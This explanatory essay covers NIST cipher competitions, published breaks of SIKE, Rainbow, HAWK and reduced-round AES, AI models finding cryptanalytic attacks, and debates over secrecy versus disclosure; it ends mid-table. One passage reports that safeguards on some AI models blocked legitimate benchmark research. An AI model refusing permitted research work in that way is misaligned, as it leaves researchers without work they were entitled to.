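In 1998, two Belgian cryptographers entered Rijndael in a public competition that NIST held to replace DES. Rijndael won, and it is now the basis of AES and of ETSI's newest radio ciphers. NIST has since held similar competitions for hash functions, ciphers for very small devices, and public-key methods that should withstand quantum computers. The records of these competitions show how many faults outsiders find in published designs and how long it takes to find them.

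### How a competition works

The competitions follow roughly the same steps:

1. NIST publishes its requirements and selection criteria.
2. Teams submit a full specification, working code and a claim about how much work it would take to break their design.
3. NIST publishes the entries, and anyone may attack them. The attacks and comments go online too.
4. NIST drops some of the entries, publishes its reasons and opens another round on the rest.

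The security claim determines what counts as a break. If a team claims that an attacker needs 2^128 steps, an attack that takes 2^90 steps breaks the design, even though nobody could carry it out. Buyers of TEA1 radios could judge the cipher's strength only by its 80-bit key length, which was misleading.

### Fifteen candidates for AES

NIST asked in September 1997 for a cipher with keys of at least 128 bits that anyone in the world could use without paying royalties. It accepted 15 entries in August 1998. By the following spring, outsiders had found serious problems in five of them. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999), in *Status Report on the First Round*, listed the attacks:

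- **MAGENTA**, from Deutsche Telekom, fell to a group of six that included Eli Biham, Lars Knudsen and Bruce Schneier. One version of their attack needs 2^64 chosen messages.
- **LOKI97** fell to Knudsen and Vincent Rijmen, who needed about 2^56 messages.
- **FROG** has weak keys, about one in a billion, that David Wagner, Niels Ferguson and Schneier could find in about 2^56 steps.
- **HPC** has groups of keys that all encrypt in the same way. Rijmen and three colleagues in Leuven found that one 128-bit key in 256 has about a billion equivalents.
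- **DEAL** is no stronger with a 192-bit key than with a 128-bit one, as Stefan Lucks showed.

None of these attacks was practical. The attack on LOKI97 needed 2^56 messages, which would fill more than a million terabytes. But the contest had sounder candidates, so NIST could reject a cipher for a theoretical weakness before anyone depended on it.

Most of the attackers were also competitors. Biham and Knudsen had helped design Serpent, Schneier, Wagner and Ferguson had worked on Twofish, and Rijmen was one of Rijndael's two designers. According to Bellovin, openness is useful only if enough competent people have a motive to look. A competition gives the designers of each entry a motive to attack the others.

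However, NIST received no security analysis of some AES candidates, so it could not rank the entries by a score. It kept Serpent, Twofish, Rijndael, IBM's MARS and RSA Laboratories' RC6 for a second round, which drew 37 papers and 136 sets of public comments, according to Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*.

Scrutiny had narrowed the field, but nobody found a serious attack on any of the five finalists, so it did not settle the choice among them. In October 2000, NIST chose only Rijndael, for its combination of security, speed and flexibility. Some people had argued for a second algorithm in case the first failed, but NIST said most of those at the final conference preferred a single standard, which would be cheaper to build into products.

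After a quarter of a century, the best published attack on the full AES cipher is only about four times faster than trying every key.

### The post-quantum contest

A large quantum computer could factor big numbers and compute discrete logarithms, which would break RSA and Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In 2016 NIST asked for replacements. It received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. It chose four in July 2022 and added a fifth, HQC, in 2025. NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* describes that addition as the end of that phase.

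*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of tasks for testing whether AI systems can break ciphers. It includes the losing candidates from four NIST contests.

| Contest | Years | Losing candidates | Out in the first round | Out later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1997–2000 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Hash functions (SHA-3) | 2008–2012 | 50 | 37 | 13 |
| Ciphers for small devices | 2019–2023 | 55 | 24 | 31 |
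| Post-quantum methods | from 2016 | 63 | 37 | 26 |

Of these 182 designs, 51 (28 per cent) have a published attack that someone could carry out in practice. This is a high failure rate, because most of the designers were professional cryptographers who expected expert attack. It suggests that a closed group should not be very confident in a cipher it designed just because it has found no fault in it. All of the 51 except Rainbow and SIKE had left their contest by the end of the second round, although some of the attacks may have come after the candidate had lost.

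Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, had reached the third round as a finalist. Its public key is a large set of quadratic equations, and its secret key is a hidden layered structure that makes the equations easy to solve. In February 2022 Ward Beullens published a faster way to find part of that structure. His attack recovered a key of the smallest size in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

### How the SIKE attack worked

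SIKE was a method for agreeing on a key, based on a design from 2011. NIST advanced it to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that broke its smallest proposed size in about an hour on one processor core.

SIKE uses elliptic curves, the sets of points that also underlie Dual_EC_DRBG, and maps between them called isogenies. All users start from the same public curve. In the smallest version, one user takes a secret walk of 137 steps from curve to curve, with about three choices at each step, and publishes the final curve. There are about 3^137, or 2^217, possible walks, and nobody knows a fast way to find the secret one from the starting and final curves alone.

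However, two users also have to combine their walks to get a shared key. To make this possible, each publishes where the secret walk sends two agreed points on the starting curve. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) identifies this extra information as what the attack exploited. In outline, the attacker:

1. guesses a small part of the secret walk
2. uses the published points to glue two elliptic curves together into a single two-dimensional surface
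3. follows a chain of maps from this surface, which the points also determine
4. checks where the chain ends. If the guess was right, the last surface splits back into two curves, and if it was wrong, this almost never happens
5. keeps the right guess and goes on to the next part of the walk.

The attacker can check whether each part of the walk is correct separately from the rest, so finding the whole walk takes at most a few hundred tests instead of 2^217.

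Ernst Kani had published the theorem that determines when the surface splits 25 years earlier, in 1997, in work on the geometry of curves that had no connection to cryptography. The people who studied SIKE mostly worked with single elliptic curves and had no obvious reason to look at surfaces. Some distrusted the extra points, and Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that they weakened certain variants. Publishing a design makes it available to everyone, but does not ensure that the person who knows the relevant theorem will read it.

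The contest still caught SIKE before it became a standard, though only after 11 years in public and five years of organised review. Other isogeny schemes survived because they do not reveal the extra points this way. One of them, SQIsign, is a candidate in NIST's current signature contest.

### Soliloquy, a closed design that failed

GCHQ was working on post-quantum methods in secret before NIST's contest began. In 2007 a member of CESG, the group that had invented non-secret encryption, proposed Soliloquy, a fast scheme with small keys. Between 2010 and 2013 its designers worked out a quantum attack on it and abandoned it. Peter Campbell, Michael Groves and Dan Shepherd described the scheme and the attack in 2014 in *Soliloquy: A Cautionary Tale*.

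Soliloquy's secret key is a small number in an extended system of whole numbers, and its public key describes all the multiples of that number. Other numbers have the same multiples, as 5 and −5 do among ordinary whole numbers, but nearly all of them are enormous. A quantum computer can find one of these enormous numbers. The attacker then takes logarithms, which turns the problem of shrinking that number into finding the nearest point in a regular grid. This is usually hard in many dimensions, but it is easy for this grid.

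The case supports Ellis's view of closed communities, since a small group found a deep flaw in its own design and dropped it before anyone relied on it. NIST's contest did no better with SIKE. But during those years, academics were building on the same problem without knowing about the attack. In 2010, Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren published an encryption scheme that relied on that problem. GCHQ's secrecy left other researchers working on an idea that its staff already knew, or would soon learn, was unsafe against quantum computers, though it did not put GCHQ's own users at risk.

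Publication also improved the attack. The 2014 paper only sketched some of the steps, and over the next two years academics proved that those steps worked.

Closed groups sometimes contribute directly to open contests. In April 2022 MATZOV, an Israeli military unit, posted an internal audit of leading post-quantum candidates to NIST's public mailing list after months of consultation with NIST. MATZOV estimated in *Improved Dual Lattice Attack* (2022) that three of them, including the later winner Kyber, fell below NIST's required security level. Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles then showed that an assumption behind attacks of this kind could not hold in the range that mattered. Carrier, Meyer-Hilfiger and colleagues revived the attack with a different method in *Selected Algorithm 2022 OFFICIAL COMMENT* (2025) and estimated a security loss of 3.5 to 12.3 bits. Ducas replied on the same public list,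 so the argument over Kyber has continued well after NIST chose it.

### Attacks that were wrong

Outsiders also catch errors in attacks. On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper that claimed a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the security of several of NIST's winners, including Kyber, depends on how hard it is to find particular points in one. Chen's algorithm did not apply to the versions of these problems that protect Kyber, but it would have cast doubt on all lattice-based cryptography. Eight days later Chen announced that two readers, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick, had independently found an error in the ninth step that he could not repair.

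A similar episode took less than two weeks in August 2026. Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s had inspired the quantum attack on RSA, posted an algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, slides from a conference talk on 16 August, Saarinen (2026) reports that he had used an AI model to check the proof and that it flagged two of the supporting results as apparently wrong. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had meanwhile written a paper showing that the algorithm does not work.

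A mistaken attack can lead people to replace a sound method with a worse one. Soliloquy's designers were right to drop it, but if their attack on it had been wrong, as Chen's was, only their own colleagues could have caught the error.

### HAWK

In 2022 NIST opened another contest for signatures. It received 50 submissions, accepted 40, and narrowed them to 14 in October 2024 and to nine in May 2026. HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme from a team that included Ducas and Pulles, was the only lattice scheme among the nine.

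Its secret key is a set of arrows that generate a simple square grid. The public key lists the arrows' lengths and the angles between them, in the form of products, but does not give their directions. For example, if the secret arrows are (2, 1) and (1, 1), the public key contains:

- 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the first arrow multiplied by itself
- 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, the second multiplied by itself
- 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, the first multiplied by the second.

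An attacker who finds any two arrows with whole-number coordinates that give 5, 2 and 3 can forge signatures. Finding them is trivial in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes meant for real use, has 1,024 dimensions.

HAWK keeps its keys small by building the arrows out of polynomials, which have symmetries. For instance, replacing x with −x turns 3 + 2x + x² into 3 − 2x + x². Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that a suitable hidden symmetry of the grid would halve the number of security bits, but nobody knew of one that an attacker could find. Earlier attacks on this type of problem had all used a different symmetry, complex conjugation.

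Anthropic's AI system Claude found that the change from x to −x leads to one. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe an attack with three steps:

1. Consider the matrix that relates the secret key to its own image after every x becomes −x. The attacker does not know this matrix. But the public key gives enough equations to confine it to a new lattice with half as many dimensions, where it is one of the shortest vectors.
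2. Search the new lattice for its shortest vectors. This is the expensive part. A method that Ducas had published for lattices of a similar shape breaks the search into blocks of 257 dimensions for HAWK-512. The designers had assumed that an attacker would need blocks of 452.
3. Use van Gent and Pulles's method to turn the right vector into a working key.

| Size | Intended use | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
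|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | challenge for attackers | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | real signatures | 2^150 | at most 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | real signatures | 2^288 | at most 2^182 |

The figures in the first row come from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) and measure something slightly different from the others. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* notes that the technical paper does not contain that pair of numbers and gives 2^62 and 2^38 for the work of a single search. Either way, the attack makes HAWK-256 tens of millions of times easier to break, or nearly that. Straznickas and Weis recovered two HAWK-256 keys, each in a few hours on one 96-core server. The larger sizes cannot yet be broken in practice, though the less cautious estimate for HAWK-512, made with the designers' own methods, is only about 2^81.

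The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Several copies of the model, Claude Mythos Preview, worked together and exchanged messages. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The researcher supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and gave mostly practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

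### Two years of review and one day

Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, though Ducas said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had nearly succeeded. NIST had asked in May for more analysis of the assumption that failed. An anonymous paper dated 17 July contained a weaker attack by a different route, which Hengyi Luo later said he had produced with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A human researcher also reached similar results in the week of the announcement. Claude therefore probably brought the discovery forward by months at most, and it used mathematics that the open contest had already produced.

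Outsiders also tested weaker claims about HAWK. On 25 June four researchers, including Cong Ling, proposed an attack that would have been far more damaging than Claude's if four assumptions about number theory were true. Saarinen spent two days building it with AI models. The attack worked in 17 of 2,467 trials with 8 dimensions and in none of 51 trials with 16. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption. For the attack to be fast, doubling the dimensions had to multiply the number of attempts by about eight, but a quantity that governs the number of attempts grew by a factor of 361. He published this refutation on 5 July.

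Anthropic had already sent HAWK's designers a correct attack privately in June, and they checked it and helped to credit the earlier work it relied on. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July. The team withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News, because doubling its parameters would restore the security but make it uncompetitive. Nobody used HAWK, so delaying publication protected no users. The delay gave the designers time to confirm the result, which is probably why they could withdraw HAWK so quickly. But for about a month, other people kept studying a scheme that its own team had reason to give up.

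Ducas said that his team had deliberately pushed HAWK towards maximum efficiency and had gone "one step too far". That risk is reasonable in a contest, because a failure wastes little more than the work of designers and reviewers. NXP took a similar risk with the small circuit of its MIFARE card, but its customers bore the consequences.

### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic announced a second result on the same day, an attack on a weakened version of AES. The full cipher with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, and cryptanalysts measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best earlier attacks took about 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven.

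The seven-round attack dates from 2013. The attacker guesses nine bytes of key material, uses them to strip away the outer rounds, and checks whether the result for the middle four rounds appears in a huge precomputed table. Each byte the attacker avoids guessing makes the search up to 256 times faster. One way to avoid guessing a byte is to look only at properties it cannot affect. If the byte only changes the order of a list, for example, the attacker can ignore the order and count how often each value occurs.

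Claude found a property that also survives a more complicated change. With ordinary numbers, for example, doubling 2, 5 and 11 and adding 1 to each gives 5, 11 and 23. The ratio (11 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 3 stays the same, since (23 − 5) / (11 − 5) is also 3. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, explain that similar ratios cancel the unknown key byte in AES because its lookup table follows a simple algebraic formula. AES's designers chose a formula partly to show that they had hidden nothing in the table, after years of suspicion that something was hidden in DES's tables.

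Computing the new property was so slow at first that it cancelled the gain. After further improvements, the attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps instead of 2^99, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster. But both the old attack and the new one need the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. Counting those messages as well as the steps, *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* puts the improvement at 2.7 bits, a factor of about six. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the new attack a modest advance and much less interesting than the HAWK attack.

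Checking the AES result took longer than finding it. The first runs had ended with Claude insisting that there was "nothing easy to find", and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something hard. After that it took three days to reach the main idea and a few more to refine it, at a cost of about $100,000. Nasr and Carlini, who are not cryptographers by training, then spent nearly a month making sure that it was correct. Nobody can run an attack of 2^89 steps, so they:

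- ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key
- used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that wrong keys rarely pass the test
- timed the individual steps of both the old and the new attack on real hardware.

The HAWK attack was much easier to confirm, because anyone can run the code and see whether the recovered key signs a message.

### What the models break

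CryptanalysisBench tests how well AI models can break cryptographic designs. Fluri and colleagues, who include three researchers at Anthropic, gave five models 191 designs to attack, nearly all of them from NIST's contests. A model receives the source code and must write a program that, for example, recovers a key or forges a message. A separate computer holds the secrets and reruns the program with new ones, so a plausible but wrong answer earns no credit.

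On 49 designs with known practical breaks, the models succeeded in 65 to 86 per cent of cases, though they may have reproduced some of the published attacks from their training data. No model broke SIKE, although the attack has been public since 2022, because turning the mathematics into working code took too long.

The other 142 designs had no practical attack that was fast enough for the first group. The models broke 14 of these at full strength, but ten of the breaks exploited programming errors in the sample code and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only two were new flaws in the design itself:

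- **SpoC**, a cipher for small devices, normally scrambles its internal state before it uses the key to protect anything. If the message is empty, one version skips this step. Two requests, one of them with an empty message, then reveal enough to run the scrambling backwards and read off the whole 128-bit key. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found this independently.
- **KINDI**, a post-quantum method for sending keys, left out a standard check to save time. Its designers had a proof that the check was unnecessary. Mythos 5 found the proof to be wrong and used the missing check to recover the secret key.

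Both designs had been public for years. The SpoC flaw is simple enough that a careful reader could have found it in an afternoon, which suggests that probably few people had looked closely at a cipher that did not win. NIST publishes everything in its contests, but reviewers concentrate on the entries that seem likely to become standards.

### Cheap scrutiny for published designs

Two days after the HAWK announcement, Ling wrote to NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". AI had helped to refute his own group's attack and had also found a better one. He also imagined a worst case in which AI breaks every system that people have designed.

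Green is less worried about ciphers like AES, which designers deliberately make too messy to untangle. He thinks public-key methods are more exposed because they rest on a few neatly structured problems that too few people have studied. Most of the world hasn't finished moving to post-quantum methods, so a flaw found now would be easier to fix than one found in ten years.

But competitions will have to deal with many more claims. If a model can produce an attack in a week and two people need a month to check it, reviewers will fall behind. Saarinen has argued that AI-assisted attacks should come with a computer-checked proof or a working demonstration on a smaller version of the scheme. That requirement would have exposed the flaw in Ling's attack before publication. It would be harder to apply to the AES attack, because a demonstration on a miniature cipher doesn't settle whether the attack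 works on the real one.

### Little-studied ciphers

The change is probably greatest for designs that experts have ignored. LEA, a cipher for small devices, is an international standard with 24 rounds. The best published attack on a 13-round version needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic reports that Claude can now recover the key to that version with fewer than 2^30 messages in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is still safe, but its safety margin is smaller than previously thought.

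*AI Broke a NIST Candidate* argues that secret ciphers in industrial and defence products face the most danger, since some have seemed strong only because nobody capable had examined them. Secrecy still stops an attacker who cannot get the design, but GSM, MIFARE and TETRA show that a determined group can usually extract it from a product. Until now the group then needed skilled cryptanalysts, and outsiders took years to publish a full analysis of GEA-1 or TEA3. If a model can do part of that work for $100,000 or less, secrecy protects a cipher for less time. Public ciphers that have had little study, such as TEA2 and its successors, face the same risk, although defenders can also use models to analyse them.

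### Closed groups with their own models

An agency or company can also run such a model on a design it never publishes. This weakens one of the main arguments for open scrutiny, that a closed group has too few people to find its own mistakes. A reviewer as skilled as Mythos 5 would probably have noticed SpoC's missing step, and might well have noticed MIFARE's predictable random numbers or the weakness in SHA-0.

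The HAWK attack suggests a limit to this. Claude read widely in the published literature before it found anything, and several of the papers it built on were about HAWK or the exact problem behind it. Researchers wrote those papers because HAWK was public. A model that examines a secret design can use published general mathematics, but it can't start from other people's attacks that nearly worked. Models also miss flaws. Of the five that Fluri and colleagues tested, three missed the flaw in SpoC and four missed the one in KINDI, so a group that relies on a single model may trust a clean result too much.

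A closed group can also use a model to find flaws in other people's ciphers and keep them secret, as IBM and the NSA kept the technique of differential cryptanalysis secret. Anthropic published its two attacks after sharing advance copies with the US government and companies. It wrote that researchers, governments and industry still have to work out what to do when a model breaks a cipher that people are using.

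Access to the best models is uneven. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work, and they could use Mythos 5 only through their colleagues at Anthropic. Mythos 5 broke 61 of the 142 harder designs, counting breaks of weakened versions, while GLM-5.2, the only model tested that anyone can download and run, broke 24. Saarinen compares the restrictions to the American government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s, and wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography so that independent researchers can keep up.

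## Arguments over when disclosure helps security, 1977 to today

The American government first tried to restrain open research on cryptography in the late 1970s. At the time, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year. Officials predicted serious harm if this open research continued. Later writers tried to work out more generally when publication helps attackers and when it helps defenders.

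### The attempt to restrain publication

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference that would include more of them. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution, because export law counted cryptography as a weapon. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Bobby Inman, who had become the agency's director that summer, denied that it had tried to suppress academic work. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

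According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the university's lawyer told Hellman that publication was probably legal and that Stanford would defend him, but that if he lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". The lawyer also thought that a long court case would be harder on a student than on a professor. At the conference in October, Hellman therefore presented the papers of his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig while they stood on the stage, and the government took no action.

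In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. His university had applied for a patent on the device. The order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them within the year.

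Hellman recalled that some officials wanted papers like these to be "born classified", even if their authors had never seen a secret document. Inman sought a law like the one for atomic secrets, but Congress was not interested. The NSA also reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the research. According to an internal NSA history, the agency failed to stop the grant Ron Rivest used to develop RSA because his proposal was too vague for anyone to notice the threat.

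The remaining option was persuasion. A panel of academics and the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary scheme, which began in 1981. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would reply with any objections and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and was free to ignore the outcome. Davida was the panel's only dissenter, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

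By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, settling both cases with the authors. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Inman recalled that the scheme stopped working after about a decade, as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

### The harm that Inman predicted

In *The NSA Perspective on Telecommunications Protection in the Nongovernmental Sector*, Inman (1979) publicly argued the agency's case, warning of a "very real and critical danger" that unrestrained public discussion would damage the government's ability to read foreign messages and protect its own.

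Wallerstein lists three ways this could happen. Foreign governments might adopt published ciphers that the NSA could not easily break, or learn from published attacks that their existing ciphers were weak. Published work might also endanger an American cipher. The NSA could not replace its machines quickly, since some dated from soon after the Second World War and it was designing others to last until 2030.

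An internal NSA history from 1981 said that publications on cryptography were more likely to educate foreign governments than to endanger American ciphers. It also said that publication might bring benefits, since most American military voice calls were still unencrypted and cheap commercial equipment might protect some of them.

There is little evidence that the harm occurred. Inman later said the damage was smaller than he had feared because the academics' ideas were adopted slowly. Bomgardner, writing for the NSA's own history centre, concludes that "the cryptologic world did not end" and that the agency continued to succeed, often with academic help. In 2020 the NSA inducted Whitfield Diffie into its Hall of Honor. But nobody outside the agency can count the messages it failed to read, and its later programmes to weaken commercial encryption would have made little sense unless published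 cryptography had been hindering its work.

So Inman was probably right that open research would lead the NSA to lose some intelligence, though wrong about how soon. He also gave too little weight to what everyone else would gain. He told Stanford Magazine that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could get their ciphers into use. He mentioned the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as the kind of loss he now worried about.

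### Kantrowitz on what secrecy does to judgment

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had run a large research laboratory, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that a country gains more from its own openness than its rivals do, at least over a long peacetime competition. He thought that technology improves when people propose unexpected ideas and others eliminate the errors, and that secrecy slows both.

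Someone with an unwelcome idea in an open field can first win support outside the organisation, but in a secret project they have to convince superiors who may have staked their careers on the existing plan. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anybody important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people have reasons to keep. Outside critics can attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings if the work is open, but inside a secret project the argument becomes a political fight in technical language. Staff also learn that classification hides waste and protects careers, and the habit of using it for those purposes spreads.

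This takes time, and Kantrowitz used that to explain why secret wartime science succeeded. The people who joined the new laboratories at the start of the Second World War brought the habits of open research with them, so secrecy worked well for a few years.

He also questioned the NSA's fear that a handful of academics would reveal weaknesses that other countries' secret experts had missed. If those experts could miss them, he asked, why couldn't the NSA's? But the NSA was worried about countries with less expertise than its own. According to the 1981 history, some information would be of little use to the Soviet Union, which was already sophisticated, but extremely valuable to other countries. The closed community's 16-year lead in differential cryptanalysis also shows that a strong secret group can be well ahead of the public.

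Kantrowitz offered few examples and no measurements of decline, and evidence of decline is hard to find in the record. GCHQ had been working in secret for decades when its staff invented public-key cryptography, and some forty years later it found the fatal flaw in Soliloquy, its own post-quantum scheme. The NSA repaired SHA-0 before any outsider is known to have noticed the fault. These cases are also weak evidence, because agencies choose which successes to release. But whether the harm from secrecy grows matters a great deal for policy, because an agency can reasonably accept a harm that stays about the same every year. Only a growing harm would support Kantrowitz's advice to treat secrecy as a short-term weapon.

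His idea of cherished errors holds up better. ETSI's experts already knew that TEA1 had a 32-bit key, but they needed somebody to object to it, and the police forces with the most reason to object did not know the key was that short.

### Anderson's equivalence result

In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Ross Anderson, the Cambridge researcher who had helped propose the first attack on A5/1, argued that under ideal conditions hiding a design favors neither attackers nor defenders. He based the argument on the theory of software testing.

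Suppose a program has many flaws, and a random test has probability E of triggering a particular one. The chance that this flaw survives t tests is about e^(−Et). If the testers repair every flaw they find, it adds E × e^(−Et) to the chance that the next test will fail. After 1,000 tests:

- a flaw with E = 0.1 adds practically nothing, because the testers have almost certainly removed it
- a flaw with E = 0.001 adds about 0.00037
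- a flaw with E = 0.00001 adds only about 0.00001, because so few tests trigger it.

The flaws that matter most are therefore those with E close to 1/t. Now suppose that rare flaws are spread evenly, with as many between one in 100 and one in 1,000 as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The number that matter then stays about the same as testing continues, while each gets rarer in proportion to 1/t. In symbols, the density of flaws is K/E, where K measures how many there are, and the total failure rate is

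∫ (K/E) × E × e^(−Et) dE = K ∫ e^(−Et) dE = K/t.

Ten times as much testing therefore makes the program only ten times as reliable. (Anderson's main formula leaves out the first E, but the appendix includes it.)

Hiding the design makes each flaw λ times harder to find. If the testers also work without the design, their t tests accomplish only as much as t/λ tests done with it, so the failure rate would be λK/t instead of K/t for anyone who could see the design. But the attackers cannot see it either, which makes them λ times slower and brings the rate back to K/t.

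For example, suppose K is 5, the testers run one test an hour for 10,000 hours, and hiding the design makes flaws five times harder to find.

| Who can see the design | The testing is worth | An attacker finds a flaw in about |
|---|---|---|
| testers and attackers | 10,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| neither | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| only the testers | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| only the attackers | 2,000 hours | 400 hours |

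Anderson had commercial software in mind, where customers without the source code do most of the testing, so the first two rows apply. An agency that designs a cipher for itself hopes the third row applies. The fourth row applies when a hostile government has obtained a secret specification and honest outsiders have not.

The same formula gives the amount of outside testing needed to make publication worthwhile. In the third row, secrecy makes the attackers five times slower. Publication gives up that advantage, so a published design that no outsiders examine is less secure than it would be if kept secret. To improve security, publication must bring total testing to more than 50,000 hours, with over 40,000 of them from outsiders.

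The result needs enough flaws for luck to average out. Large programs have dozens or hundreds, but a cipher may have only one or two that matter, so the formula is at best a loose guide to ciphers. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, stressed that the ideal conditions rarely hold and that the exceptions are the interesting part. Several of them matter for cryptography:

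- Skilled reviewers are scarce, and hostile ones are often better than paid ones. In the early 1990s, German students who could no longer watch *Star Trek* legally put great effort into breaking Sky TV's encryption.
- Repairs are slow. The formula assumes that testers fix a flaw as soon as they find it, but IBM typically fixed a mainframe bug the eighth time someone reported it. GEA-1 was still in new phones years after ETSI banned it.
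- Flaws are often related. Few outsiders looked at the processors that protect cash-machine PINs until researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more attacks soon followed.
- Somebody may have planted the flaw. That person needs no time to find it, so secrecy slows down only the people who might expose it.

Attackers also need just one flaw. Imagine a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 flaws, with only a one in a thousand chance that the attacker's is among them. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, concluded from such cases that publishing and repairing a flaw may do net harm, because the repaired system is hardly any safer while an unrepaired one becomes trivial to attack. This argument is serious for operating systems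 but much weaker for a cipher with one fatal weakness, where a single repair can greatly improve security.

### Swire's covered pit

Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton White House on privacy, wanted to reconcile the computer experts' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the soldiers' slogan that loose lips sink ships. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) imagined a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but it will not stop the next one if the first survives, or if a friend sees him fall and tells others where the pit is.

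Secrecy therefore works best when an attacker gets one try, learns little from it and cannot tell anyone else. People attacking software can usually try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they find. Suppose a program has twelve possible ways in, and trying any of eleven freezes it permanently. A hacker with one copy will probably lose it, but one with twelve copies can try every way in and post online which one works.

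Phones and smart cards resemble the program. An attacker can buy as many as needed and experiment at home, as the Radboud group did with MIFARE readers. A military cipher machine under guard is more like the pit, so the NSA could reasonably expect more protection from secrecy than NXP could. Swire also noted that a defender can keep moving the pits, so that every attack is like the first. Changing a key has the same effect and is much easier than changing a cipher.

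Hidden cameras are different because an intruder can walk past one many times without noticing it. This may be why secret codebreaking methods last so much longer than secret ciphers. A phone contains its cipher, but a government can read someone's messages without revealing its method, or even that it is reading them.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorted cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

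| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | public domain | open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | military | information sharing |

The military can limit a warning to its own people and order them to act on it. A company with millions of customers it doesn't know can do neither, so it has more to gain from publishing the warning.

Aitel (2004), in a reply on a security mailing list, rejected the comparison with physical security because people notice when someone steals their chair but may not know that someone has hacked their computer. His objection is especially strong for eavesdropping. In Swire's example, the defender learns from each attack and digs a better pit. Police forces that used TEA1 could not learn from attacks that left no trace, so they depended on someone publishing the flaw. In an exchange on the blog Shostack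 + Friends, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. This is a practical weakness of the model because its advice depends on that estimate.

### What the historical cases can prove

The broken phone, card and radio ciphers are a poor sample of secret designs, because outsiders can only study a secret cipher that somebody has leaked, extracted or declassified. The NSA's old machines may have been excellent, or they may have had flaws that a foreign agency found and never mentioned. Georges Painvin's victims learned only decades later that he had broken their cipher. The ciphers outsiders have not seen could therefore strengthen or weaken the argument against secret design.

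Agencies have good reasons not to disclose which ciphers they can break. The 1981 NSA history explained why its staff should not say whether they could break DES. A "no" would reveal an upper limit on the agency's codebreaking ability, and a "yes" would reveal a lower limit. Either answer would help opponents judge the security of their own ciphers.

The reasons for failure also vary. Eleven of the secret designs that outsiders have been able to study fall into four groups:

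| Outcome | Designs |
|---|---|
| weakened on purpose | A5/2, GEA-1, TEA1, TEA4 |
| key shortened under political pressure | A5/1 |
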